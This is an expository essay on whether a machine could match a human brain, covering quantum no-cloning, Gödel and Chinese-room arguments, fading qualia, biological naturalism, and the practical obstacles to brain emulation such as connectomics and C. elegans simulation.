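If a and b are ordinary numbers, measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability a² and 1 with probability b². The measurement destroys the combination, so it reveals very little about a and b.

Now suppose that a machine correctly turns 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Quantum processes are linear, which means that what the machine does to a combination follows from what it does to each part. It must therefore turn the combination above into

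a|00⟩ + b|11⟩

But two separate copies of the qubit would together be in the state

a²|00⟩ + ab|01⟩ + ab|10⟩ + b²|11⟩

If a² and b² are both one half, measuring two real copies gives 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often. Measuring the machine's output gives only 00 and 11, so the machine has not copied the qubit.

The theorem allows someone who knows how to prepare a state to prepare it again. It also allows quantum teleportation, which recreates an unknown state somewhere else but destroys the original. So even with unlimited technology, a method that worked for any unknown state could move Ruth's complete quantum state but not copy it.

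Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, explores whether this could make people impossible to copy or predict. In his "freebit picture", some qubits have states that nobody could discover, even as probabilities, because they have been undisturbed since the beginning of the universe. Chaos in the brain might amplify one of these qubits until it affected a decision. Aaronson argues that ordinary randomness would not be enough, because if a robot took its random numbers from radioactive decay, replacing them with computer-generated ones would not take away its free will.

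Aaronson offers the freebit picture as a proposal that evidence could refute, and he is sceptical of it himself. It requires suitable qubits to exist and to reach the brain intact. It also depends on how long they take to affect a decision and whether they have other visible effects, which someone could measure to predict the decision. Nobody knows whether brains meet these conditions.

The evidence so far suggests that brains don't depend on quantum detail of this kind. Aaronson doubts that the brain is a quantum computer, partly because the delicate states such a computer needs are unlikely to survive in a place so warm and wet. Sandberg and Bostrom cite estimates that these states would break down in the brain within 10^−13 seconds, about ten billion times faster than neurons normally work. They found no evidence of quantum effects in the brain beyond ordinary chemistry.

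People also survive much larger disturbances than a changed qubit. Sandberg and Bostrom mention people who recovered after nearly drowning in cold water, even though their brain activity had stopped for a time. Their memories and personalities must have survived mainly in the structure of their brains. A copy of Ruth built from structure alone might therefore remember her childhood but not the last few minutes before the scan, which her brain may have held only as activity. Ruth's own quantum state changes constantly, and she remains recognisably Ruth. Kent leaves open the possibility that human identity can't be copied, perhaps for quantum reasons, but so far nothing suggests that a copy would need her exact quantum state to behave as she does.

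### What a near copy can lack

A copy can seem close to the original only because nobody has tested it in the situations where it goes wrong. The diary-trained language model that Zanichelli and colleagues imagine is an extreme case, because it has to fill in whatever the diary omits. If the diarist wrote 300 words a day for twenty years, the diary would contain about 2.2 million words, or 13 megabytes of text. Storing one bit for each of a brain's roughly 860 trillion synapses would take about 108 terabytes, some eight million times as much. A vast number of different brains could have written the same diary, and the model's internal workings need not resemble those of any of them.

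An average score can hide a copy's invented answers. If 95 of a judge's 100 questions are about events in the diary, the copy could answer those correctly, invent the other five answers and still score 95 per cent. A judge who knows that the copy's information came from the diary can ask about what isn't in it.

Zanichelli and colleagues expect a true emulation to recall a missing event or admit to having no memory of it. This slightly overestimates human memory, because people also invent childhood events and sincerely believe in them. A faithful copy of Ruth would sometimes do this too, and it would have to misremember the same things she does, which is harder than never inventing anything.

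### Comparing Ruth with herself

Ruth varies a little from day to day, so the judge can use that variation as the tolerance. The judge checks whether the copy differs from Ruth more than Ruth differs from herself on another day. Retest scoring makes this comparison for survey answers, and the judge can do the same with reaction times, memories or brain activity.

The result depends on what the judge measures. In this invented example, 0 means no difference and 100 means nothing in common:

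| What the judge compares | Ruth on two days | Ruth and her sister | Ruth and the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording of a story | 90 | 92 | 90 |
| Childhood events remembered | 10 | 60 | 25 |

The copy passes on wording, but this is weak evidence, because even Ruth's sister only just fails. Ruth's own wording changes nearly as much from day to day as it differs from her sister's. The copy fails on childhood events, even though it is much closer to Ruth than her sister is. A measure is useful only if Ruth is clearly more like herself on it than like other people.

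Kent asks whether anyone could define a general distance between two whole lives. Without one, the judge needs several measures and should require the copy to pass each, because matching the original's sense of humor doesn't make up for lacking the original's childhood memories.

The judge also has to choose carefully which other day of Ruth's life to use for comparison. Ruth at forty differs so much from Ruth at seventy that using that difference as the standard would let very poor copies pass. If the judge tests the copy three days after the scan, the fair comparison is with how much Ruth changes in three days, in similar health and after similar experiences.

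As with survey answers, the copy should vary as Ruth does. A copy that was equally cheerful every day could stay within her range and still be unlike her.

A copy that passes may still be only a near copy, because the test can't detect differences smaller than Ruth's own variation from day to day. The firm also has to measure that variation before the scan if scanning will destroy her brain, as it would with the methods Sandberg and Bostrom concentrate on.

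## Weighing the arguments over whether it is possible in principle

No firm has yet built a machine that does everything a human brain does. A firm could still argue that such a machine is possible in principle, meaning that no law of nature or theorem of mathematics rules it out, however much it would cost. The usual argument goes like this:

1. A brain is a physical system, so what it does next depends only on its present state, its inputs and the laws of physics.
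2. A computer can calculate the physics that matters as precisely as necessary.
3. A machine can use the results to move a body.
4. Therefore, some machine could do what the brain does, within any reasonable tolerance.

How much this argument would establish depends on what the computer calculates. If the computer only has to produce the right outputs, the argument supports behavioural equivalence. If it also calculates the activity of every neuron and synapse, the argument would support internal equivalence too. If it includes how synapses change, the argument would also support learning equivalence.

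Critics object to different parts of the argument. People who believe a non-physical soul moves the body deny that the brain works by physics alone. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose deny that a computer can calculate everything a human mind does. Others accept that a computer might be able to do this, but deny that anyone could find the right program by training it on human behaviour. Searle, and most of those who think only living things can be conscious, are concerned with whether the machine would understand or feel anything, and the argument doesn't claim that it would.

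### What a computer could calculate

In 1936 Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, by following a finite table of rules. *The Myth of the Turing Machine* (Eliasmith, 2002) gives the example of a machine that adds numbers written as rows of 1s. To add 2 and 3, it starts with 110111 on its tape. It replaces the 0 with a 1, moves to the end of the row and erases the last 1, which leaves 11111.

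According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can calculate anything that a person could calculate by following definite rules with pencil and paper, given unlimited time. Almost everyone accepts this claim about methods of calculation, but it doesn't imply that a brain, or anything else in nature, works by such a method.

The firm needs the physical Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can calculate what any physical system will do, or how likely each outcome is, to any desired precision. If some process in the brain could solve the halting problem, the physical thesis would be false. The original Church-Turing thesis could still be true, because nobody could turn that process into rules a person could follow with pencil and paper.

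The physical thesis is a hypothesis about nature, and known physics mostly supports it. But Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved in 1981 that an idealised wave can start in a computable state and develop into an uncomputable one. Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong replied in 2002 that this result depends on how one measures the wave, and that it doesn't offer a way to build a computer more powerful than a Turing machine. Nobody has found a process of this kind in a brain.

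The firm may not need the physical thesis if its claim is only about behaviour. A robot with sensors of limited precision can receive only a finite number of input sequences in a year, so some program could store a table listing a suitable output for each, as in Block's machine. Such a program would exist even if brains do something uncomputable, though there might then be no way to work out the table's entries. The physical thesis matters more if the firm wants to derive Ruth's behaviour from the physics of her brain, or claims that the robot matches her brain internally.

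These arguments don't show that the project is practical. *Identifying and investigating emergent behaviour in neural systems* describes "practical pessimism", the view that a brain's overall function follows in principle from its components, but that the calculation or the necessary measurements may be impossibly difficult. This view is compatible with every step of the firm's argument.

### Gödel's theorem and human mathematicians

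Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that minds are more than machines, and Penrose developed the idea in two books. Suppose a machine M proves statements about numbers from fixed axioms and is consistent, meaning it never proves two statements that contradict each other. Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that is true exactly when M never proves it. If M proved G, it could also prove a contradiction. A consistent M therefore never proves G, so G is true. Lucas concluded that we can see that G is true and M can't, and that the same holds for any other machine proposed as a model of us.

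But we have only shown that G is true *if* M is consistent, and M can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, we also have to know that M is consistent, which may be easy for a small set of axioms but would be hopeless for a program as complicated as a mathematician's brain. Mathematicians also aren't obviously consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms that Bertrand Russell showed in 1902 to be contradictory.

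Penrose's conclusion is more careful than Lucas's. In the passage that *Paradigms for computation* quotes, Penrose infers that mathematicians are not using "a knowably sound calculation procedure". Taken literally, this leaves open that they use an unsound procedure, or a sound one that nobody can know to be sound. Penrose also argues against both possibilities, but has persuaded few logicians.

People also have blind spots like the machine's. Consider the sentence "Ruth will never believe this sentence." If Ruth believes it, it is false. If she never does, it is true, and her sister can see that. We wouldn't infer that her sister has a kind of mind that Ruth lacks. C. H. Whiteley made this reply in 1962, using a sentence that Lucas could not consistently assert.

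If the Gödel argument worked, it would count against behavioural equivalence only if the equivalence had to cover mathematics with no limit on time or difficulty. It wouldn't affect the robot nurse, which has a finite number of things to say in a year and is unlikely to need to discuss unprovable statements about numbers. Penrose would also need uncomputable physics in the brain, which he looks for in a future theory of quantum gravity.

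### Speed and the choice of description

A robot could compute the same function as a nurse's brain and still take ten minutes to recognise that a patient is choking. Eliasmith illustrates this with two machines that decide whether an approaching object is friend or foe. One takes less than a second and the other nearly ten minutes, by which time a foe may have attacked. Both match the same Turing machine, because a Turing machine's description doesn't specify how long each step takes.

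One argument for functionalism is that minds are computational systems, and Turing machines completely describe computational systems without mentioning their material, so the material of a mind doesn't matter. Eliasmith objects that "computational system" has two different senses in this argument. A brain is a physical thing that computes, whereas a Turing machine describes only the computation.

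He also cites a result by the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov to argue that two implementations aren't usefully equivalent unless they are almost identical, because one needs an emulator to run the other's programs. This goes too far, because Kolmogorov's result concerns the length of programs, and an emulator on a fast enough computer can run them as fast as the original machine, as video game console emulators do.

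Like Putnam, Eliasmith thinks that equivalence defined by machine tables is too easy to find in physical systems, but he thinks it can also be too hard to find. He imagines two adding machines, one made of silicon and one of water pipes, that have the same four-state table. An investigator without their plans could describe their electrons and molecules in countless ways and might never find the four states.

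The firm can answer both objections by stating the level of detail in advance, counting response times among the outputs, and disturbing the system. If a valve really holds one of the adder's four states, changing its position should change the sum as the table predicts. A description invented afterwards to make an unrelated machine match will usually fail this test. Eliasmith himself wants a notion of equivalence that includes limits on time and computing resources. His objections are good reasons to state claims of behavioural and internal equivalence more carefully, but they don't show that no machine could achieve either kind.

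### Finding the program by learning from people

Even if a suitable program exists, someone has to find it. In the abstract of *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim a formal proof that creating systems with human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". Their argument in the paper concerns only one method, machine learning from examples of human behaviour.

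Van Rooij and colleagues grant that human cognition is a form of computation. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including those not yet invented. She can collect as many examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person did in it. She must find a program, no longer than a fixed limit, that behaves roughly like a human.

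The standard for "roughly human" is very low. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours, and let B_s contain those that would be human-like in situation s. For a randomly drawn situation, the program has to satisfy

Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here |B_s|/|B| is the chance of choosing a suitable behaviour at random, n measures how complex the situations are, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat chance. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are suitable, random choice succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and a program that succeeds 1.1 per cent of the time might be good enough. The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed number d. Dr. Ingenia's method can also fail sometimes, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink faster than that.

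A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so fast with the size of the input, n, that no computer could solve large cases. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that Dr. Ingenia's problem is NP-hard, which means an efficient method for it would also yield efficient methods for a huge family of other problems. Most computer scientists believe no such methods exist.

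Their proof starts from a different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a collection of strings of ones and zeros, each labeled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either a short program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to find out which, and the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that it is hard.

Suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method. She could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviour, run her method, and test the resulting program on fresh examples. If the program beat chance, she would know that a perfect program existed. If repeated attempts all failed to beat chance, she could be confident that none existed. She would then have solved Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, so if that is impossible, she can't have an efficient learning method.

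Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this reasoning. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof assumes one that works on any examples a computer can generate efficiently. Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow grammar.

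Structure can make an impossible learning problem easy. Suppose ten switches, with 1,024 possible settings, control a lamp. If the lamp could follow any pattern, we could observe it in 1,000 settings and still know nothing about the other 24. But if we know that only the number of switches turned on matters, 11 well-chosen examples are enough. The examples in the proof have some structure, since a short program may predict them, but they can include the output of codes designed to look random. No one has shown that ordinary human behaviour resembles such output.

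Guerzhoy adds that the same proof would imply that no machine can learn to classify the ImageNet collection of photographs, because the mathematics does not depend on the examples being human behaviour. Yet neural networks have classified those photographs successfully since 2012, helped by an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to find some patterns more readily than others, that happened to suit natural images.

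Van Rooij and colleagues present their idealised conditions as a safeguard, arguing that a task that is intractable with perfect data must be at least as hard for engineers with bad data. They also limit the examples to those that a computer can generate efficiently, a restriction that Guerzhoy reports van Rooij has stressed. Neither point closes the gap, because the restriction still allows the codes, and a problem with perfect data may not be easier than the real one if it includes patterns that people never produce. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) likewise treats the argument as a flawed proof.

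Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that the apparent success of current AI is no counterexample, because its performance can't keep scaling up. No single success could refute a theorem about what happens as situations grow more complex. For the same reason, the theorem wouldn't show at what level of complexity training must fail, and that level might lie beyond anything people encounter. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, so the question remains open.

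Even a repaired proof would apply only to behavioural equivalence reached by training on behaviour. A firm that built Ruth's copy from a scan wouldn't be using Dr. Ingenia's method, and a firm that designed a child machine by hand wouldn't be either. The second firm would face the same difficulty, though, if it tried to find the child's learning rule by training on examples of what children do.

### The Chinese room

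Suppose the firm succeeds, and its robot talks and acts like a person. Searle argued in 1980 that a machine could do this without understanding anything. He imagined himself in a room, unable to read Chinese, with an English rulebook that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in response to those that come in. By following the rules, he could convince people outside that they were writing to a Chinese speaker, and still not understand a word. Since a computer running a program also just follows rules for handling symbols, he concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

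The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But there might then be two sets of abilities in one head. If someone asked him in English what the last message meant, he would have no idea, yet he could use the memorised rules to produce an excellent answer in Chinese. His ignorance doesn't settle whether the process he carries out involves understanding.

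The example also leads us to picture one man with a fairly thick book. Searle extended it to a program that simulates a Chinese speaker's brain, and imagined himself running the program with water pipes and valves. If he took one second for each of 860 trillion synapses, a single round of updates would take about 27 million years. Our intuitions about the room are therefore a poor guide to a system of that size, though this doesn't refute Searle, because working faster wouldn't help him understand Chinese.

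Searle often compared a simulated mind to a simulated storm, which doesn't make anyone wet. In the discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a commenter replies that a simulated calculator really does add. The disagreement is therefore over whether understanding is more like rain or arithmetic, and the Chinese room doesn't settle which. Searle's argument doesn't count against behavioural equivalence, which he grants from the start. In the version with the simulated brain, he also grants that the internal pattern of activity matches, and denies only that the pattern is enough for a mind.

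### Replacing neurons one at a time

Another thought experiment starts with someone who certainly has a mind. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that replaces a conscious patient's brain layer by layer. The surgeon scans a layer, writes a program that simulates it, and lets the patient press a button to switch between tissue and simulation. When the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent and removes the tissue. By the end the skull is empty, and Moravec thinks the patient's mind has moved into the computer running the simulation.

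In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) uses this kind of case in an argument about qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. He argues that any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious brain has the same experiences, provided the organisation matches in enough detail to fix all the brain's dispositions to behave.

He begins by supposing the opposite, that a silicon robot could be organised exactly like him but experience nothing. A series of cases connects him to the robot, each with a few more neurons replaced by chips that respond to every input as those neurons would. Experience has to disappear somewhere along the series. If it vanished all at once, swapping a single neuron for a chip and back again would turn a whole field of experience off and on, which would be unlike anything else in nature, so experience would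 have to fade gradually.

Chalmers imagines a man called Joe, who is halfway along a series of cases between Chalmers himself and the robot. Joe has the same functional organisation as Chalmers, so at a basketball game he praises the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains of a throbbing headache. But he experiences only a dull pink and the slightest twinge. Although he is rational and attentive, he is wrong about nearly everything he feels. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he rejects the supposition that the robot has no experience, and concludes that it is conscious.

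That leaves open whether the robot has the *same* experiences, since it might see blue where Chalmers sees red. Chalmers therefore divides the replacement into ten steps. Red and blue are so different that at least one step must change the experience enough to notice. He imagines installing the chips for that step in his own head, as a backup beside the original neurons, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch repeatedly would make his experience of an apple alternate between two colours. Yet he would notice nothing, because either circuit has the same effect on the rest of his brain. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's case.

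The same reasoning extends to the Chinese room. Chalmers imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny person who does its job, then gradually reducing the number of people until one does all the work using written records. If experience survives every step, the system made up of the person and the records is conscious, even though the person does not share its experiences.

The gradual replacement argument does not show that anyone could make the chips. Each step starts with a chip that already does everything its neuron did, and in a brain that learns, that includes changing as the neuron would have changed. Chalmers writes that if no silicon device could do a neuron's job, a silicon system with the same organisation would be impossible, but his principle would still be true. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that the principle is even compatible with a world in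 which only neurons and similar cells can have the right organisation. The argument is therefore about consciousness, and a firm that cites it as evidence of feasibility is assuming what it has to prove.

In 1992 Searle discussed a similar operation in which, as the chips go in, the patient finds that she is going blind. She wants to cry out, but hears her own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that her horror has nowhere in the system to occur, because the remaining neurons are doing what they always did and Searle surely doesn't think that the chips are horrified. Searle also considers a case in which the patient gradually becomes paralysed. Chalmers sets this aside because the organisation would then have changed, but it is the outcome for the firm to worry about, since it would mean that the parts don't work.

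The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel objects to the dancing-colours argument in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* (2010). He suggests that if the front of the brain receives exactly the same signals as before, introspection could easily miss a real change in experience. This seems right to me. The experiment is set up so that nothing in the brain can register a difference, so the subject would report no change whether or not the colours danced. Chalmers predicts that undergoing the experiment would leave him more convinced than ever, but he would be giving weight to a report that both sides expected.

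Mogensen questions whether there has to be anyone like Joe. His reply depends on assuming that the boundary between conscious and unconscious systems is vague and that the brain activity behind consciousness works as a whole. If so, Joe's colours might never grow dull, and there could instead be a stretch of the series where it is indeterminate whether he is conscious at all. It is uncertain whether brains are like this, but the idea is no stranger than a man being wrong about all his own sensations.

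### Whether the material has to be alive

Chalmers's chips do a neuron's job without being alive. Cao objects to multiple realizability on the grounds that the brain's information processing is entangled with its metabolism, which suggests that this is harder than it sounds. Besides passing on pulses, active neurons draw more blood to the area and release substances that affect the cells around them. A chip among living neurons would have to do all of this, or its neighbours would behave differently.

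This is a serious problem for a half-replaced brain, but less serious for a machine with no cells to keep alive. Such a machine would have no blood, but it could calculate how a change in blood flow would have affected its neurons. That may be enough for a behavioural match and for an internal match at the level of neurons. A machine made of other materials can't match the brain in fine chemical detail.

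The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) goes further in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, but his subject is consciousness rather than functional equivalence. He rejects the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He draws on predictive processing, the theory that a brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its errors, and on the free energy principle, which extends a similar idea to how living things keep themselves within the limits they need to survive. On this view, experience arises from the way a living body regulates itself to stay alive.

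Philosophers call this family of views biological naturalism, and it can challenge the firm's claim in two ways. *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* describes a version on which computers of familiar kinds can't reach the kind or degree of functional sophistication that consciousness requires, perhaps because they have no metabolism. If that is right, such computers can't be functionally equivalent to a brain, but tests could count against this version if machines kept acquiring the abilities they were supposed to lack. A biological naturalist could instead accept that a machine might do everything a brain does but deny that it feels anything, which no test of behaviour, internal organisation or learning could refute.

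The published replies to Seth mostly accept that biology might matter but question his reasons. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has long argued that consciousness may depend on features of living nervous systems that ordinary computers lack. His *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* (2025) welcomes Seth's defence of a biological view but holds that Seth is probably mistaken to rely on predictive processing. *Steam-engine naturalism* also sees a problem with using these theories to rule out artificial consciousness. Machines can also make and correct predictions, and a commenter on *Contra Anil Seth* argues that the free energy principle, if correct, should make us *more* inclined to think language models are conscious.

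Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects more generally that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If consciousness depends on self-regulation, for example, engineers might build a machine that regulates itself. *Diverse Intelligence* points to hybrids of evolved and engineered material, and to very simple systems with unexpected abilities, and concludes that we are very unlikely to find convincing limits on what can be conscious. That conclusion seems too confident, because the hybrids show that the boundary of life is blurred but not that a laptop is close to it.

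According to *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, Seth is open to conscious AI that is "in some relevant sense alive". A robot that had to find its own energy, repair its own parts and keep its own chemistry in balance might qualify. An otherwise identical robot that recharged from a wall socket might not, even if the two behaved alike while working.

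## Judging whether it can be built

Even if the laws of nature allow the machine, the firm still has to build it. It could copy a brain by scanning the tissue and running a model based on the scan, or it could train a machine until its behaviour is close enough, regardless of how it works inside. Copying Ruth requires a scan because her behaviour alone doesn't determine the state of her brain. Training is the obvious way to build the robot nurse.

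### What copying a human brain would take

A copy requires recordings of the brain's activity, a map of its wiring and a computer that can run the resulting model. The table compares Zanichelli and colleagues' estimates for a human brain with what people have achieved so far. A petabyte is a thousand terabytes, a zettabyte is a billion terabytes, and an exaflop is a billion billion calculations.

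| | Whole human brain | Achieved so far |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded one by one | 86 billion | Up to about 1,200 at once, with an implant |
| Tissue mapped down to the synapses | 1 to 1.5 million mm³ | About 1 mm³, or 0.00007% |
| Storage for the scan | 1 to 1.4 zettabytes | 1.4 petabytes, for that 1 mm³ |
| Computing speed | About 10 exaflops per second | More than 10, on a Google cluster in 2023 |
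| Working memory | 1 to 3 petabytes | 5.4 petabytes, in the supercomputer El Capitan |

The estimates that make computing look like the easy part are for simplified neurons. In their full report, Zanichelli and colleagues warn that moving data between chips often takes longer than the calculations. They also leave out long-term changes in synapses, so a model of this size could not form new memories. A copy that has to learn Finnish alongside Ruth would need more computing power, but nobody knows how much more because nobody knows which details matter. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates ranged from 10^15 to 10^30 calculations per second.

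Researchers at Fudan University have run a model with 86 billion neurons, guided by brain scans of one of the team, the mathematician Jianfeng Feng. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) reports that 14,012 graphics chips took about ten hours to simulate five minutes. The scans divided Feng's brain into cubes three millimetres wide, each containing roughly two million neurons, so the researchers had to guess how individual neurons connect. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* adds that the model has five to ten times too few synapses per neuron. The researchers tuned the model until its predicted scans correlated with real ones at 0.75 across the cortex. This is weak evidence that it matches Feng's brain, because a model with so many adjustable parts can fit a few coarse scans in many ways. The run mainly shows that existing computers can simulate a network of that size,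 though much slower than real time.

Storing images of a whole brain is a problem of cost. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a cubic millimetre contains 10^15 points, so a brain of 1 to 1.4 million cubic millimetres needs 1 to 1.4 zettabytes at one byte per point. The full report uses two bytes per point, which doubles the total. Schons puts the world's entire storage capacity in 2025 at tens to hundreds of zettabytes. However, compression has shrunk similar images by a factor of up to 128, which would reduce the one-byte estimate to about 8 to 11 exabytes, or 8 to 11 million terabytes.

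Tracing the neurons is harder. The largest human sample came from the temporal cortex of a patient having epilepsy surgery. Software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses in it, but experts needed more than 3.5 hours per neuron to correct the software's mistakes, and the first release contained only 104 corrected cells. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take about 150 million years of full-time work. Schons estimates that a recent method from Google speeds up correction 84-fold, which would still leave nearly two million years of work if the same gain applied here. Imaging a whole brain within a decade would also require about 30,000 electron microscopes.

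The price of mapping a neuron has fallen quickly, though, from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 for young zebrafish. A human map would cost $8.6 trillion at $100 per neuron, but $8.6 billion at 10 cents, which is comparable to the largest scientific projects of the past. More automation might eventually get the price that low.

There is no similar trend for recording a living human brain. Nobody has recorded every neuron in any animal's brain at once. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's brain, half of a roundworm's neurons and 1 or 2 per cent of a mouse's, and most are too slow to catch individual pulses. Light scatters in tissue, so microscopes can follow single neurons only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Electrodes reach deeper but record few cells and damage tissue on the way in. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording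 a whole human brain neuron by neuron may never be possible.

### Why a wiring map is not enough

Recordings matter because the same wiring can do different things. Suppose neuron C fires when its input reaches 10, and neurons A and B each connect to it through four synapses. If every synapse adds 1, then A and B together supply only 8, and C never fires. If every synapse adds 1.5, C fires only when A and B are both active. If every synapse adds 3, either is enough. A map that shows only the connections is the same in all three cases.

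Electron microscope images of dead tissue are detailed but show little about the receptors and channels that determine how strongly a neuron responds. They do contain some clues, and Schons cites a 2021 experiment on mouse cortex in which the size of a synapse predicted its strength. He hopes software could learn many such relationships from small pieces of brain that researchers have both recorded and mapped, then infer a whole brain's activity from its structure. He compares this to software that learns to transcribe speech from recordings paired with text, but calls the idea speculative and unproven. For Ruth's copy, the software would have to work without consistent errors in any class of synapses.

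A wiring map also doesn't show the chemical messengers that drift through the tissue. In experiments on roundworms, researchers activated individual neurons with light and measured the effects on others, across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because of these chemicals.

### The worm that nobody has copied

Researchers have tried for more than 25 years to simulate the roundworm *C. elegans*, with little success, according to a 2025 essay in Asterisk by a researcher who is building such a simulation. The worm ought to be the easiest animal to copy, because it has about 300 neurons and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986.

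In 2004 a team at Hiroshima University released a virtual worm that responded to a poke on the head and did little else. The team didn't know the neurons' electrical properties, so it used machine learning to find values that produced the right response. OpenWorm, an open collaboration begun in 2011, built a far more detailed model with a body that can crawl. In the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals run only from the neurons to the body, so the virtual worm can't sense the results of its own movements.

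BAAIWorm, which Chinese researchers introduced in 2024, sends signals in both directions. It models 136 neurons in detail and moves in a realistic zigzag towards a chemical that attracts worms. But its makers checked only five neurons against direct electrical measurements, and they adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings. The Hiroshima model has much the same weakness, because values chosen to produce a known result may produce wrong results in other situations.

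Progress has been slow mainly because data is missing. For decades, researchers could measure a neuron's electrical properties only by attaching an electrode to it, and could do this for about three neurons at a time. Microscopes can now follow about 150 neurons in the head of a moving worm, but the worm's body bends and stretches, which makes individual neurons hard to track. Different laboratories also collected different kinds of data for their own purposes, and none had all the skills needed to build a complete model.

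Modellers must also decide which worm to copy. The 1986 map combined parts of five animals. In later maps, as many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections differed between worms of the same age and sex. A model assembled from many worms might therefore behave like none of them, just as an average of many lobster circuits might fail to produce the lobster's rhythm.

Current plans concentrate on collecting the missing data. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed stimulating every neuron and measuring how the others respond, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. The researcher in Asterisk wants to record thousands of worms and have software search for equations that explain their activity. In an earlier study, Simeon and colleagues trained networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. The rate at which their errors shrank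 with more data suggests that predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram for forty years without producing a convincing simulation of the worm. This is strong evidence against any firm's claim that it can copy a person from wiring alone. It doesn't show that emulation is impossible, because nobody has yet had enough data to try it properly. Fly models have done better with little more than wiring, but only for some circuits.

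The worm may also be an odd test case. In an interview with MIRI, a research institute, the neuroscientist Randal Koene pointed out that its neurons, unlike ours, mostly don't communicate in pulses. Each is so specialised that he compared the worm's 302 neurons to 302 different regions of a human brain. A method that works on the worm might therefore need major changes to work on people, and some of the difficulties with the worm might not arise in a human brain.

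### Filling the gaps with statistics

The Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005, tried to simulate a much larger brain and used statistics to estimate the connections that had not been mapped. Its leader, Henry Markram, later secured about a billion euros from the European Union for the Human Brain Project, which promised to simulate a human brain but failed to do so.

Blue Brain's most recent large model covers part of a rat's cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The researchers placed 60 types of neuron at the densities found in real tissue. They then connected neurons wherever their branches came close together, and removed connections until the number of synapses was realistic. The model reproduced the results of several laboratory experiments, and its spontaneous activity resembled that of living rats. The model that Nolte and colleagues ran twice from the same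 state was an earlier, much smaller Blue Brain model.

The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objects that such a model has realistic connections only in a statistical sense. No rat ever had this particular wiring. Degeneracy strengthens the objection, because the researchers used the model's activity as a check, and different wirings can produce the same activity. Some of their checks also came from other parts of the brain. For example, they tested the model with simulated whisker movements, although the area it represents doesn't process whisker signals.

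Even so, a statistical model could be useful for a claim about rats or people in general. It can't contain Ruth's memories, because those depend on which of her synapses are strong, and averages over many brains leave that out.

### Working out what the parts do

Koene thinks the problem goes back to the original plan. He took part in the 2007 workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's report, but told MIRI in 2014 that the report wasn't really a roadmap. He said it dealt almost entirely with scanning the brain's structure and did not explicitly address system identification, working out what an unknown component does from its input and output signals.

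Koene proposes dividing the brain into pieces small enough that a formula can predict each one's output from its input, then joining the formulas according to the wiring. An engineer can model an amplifier in the same way without opening it, by playing a range of sounds into it and measuring what comes out. Small pieces also have fewer states, which eases the problem that Moore found with testing sealed machines. Koene's main example is Ted Berger's model of how part of the hippocampus turns incoming pulses into outgoing ones, which Berger developed to build a prosthesis for it.

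The objection seems right, and work on the worm is evidence for it, since the modellers had its structure but not the functions. But Koene's solution needs sensors wherever signals enter and leave a piece, throughout a living brain. He hoped for tiny wireless implants that could float in the tissue. Without something like them, system identification has the same limits as any other recording method.

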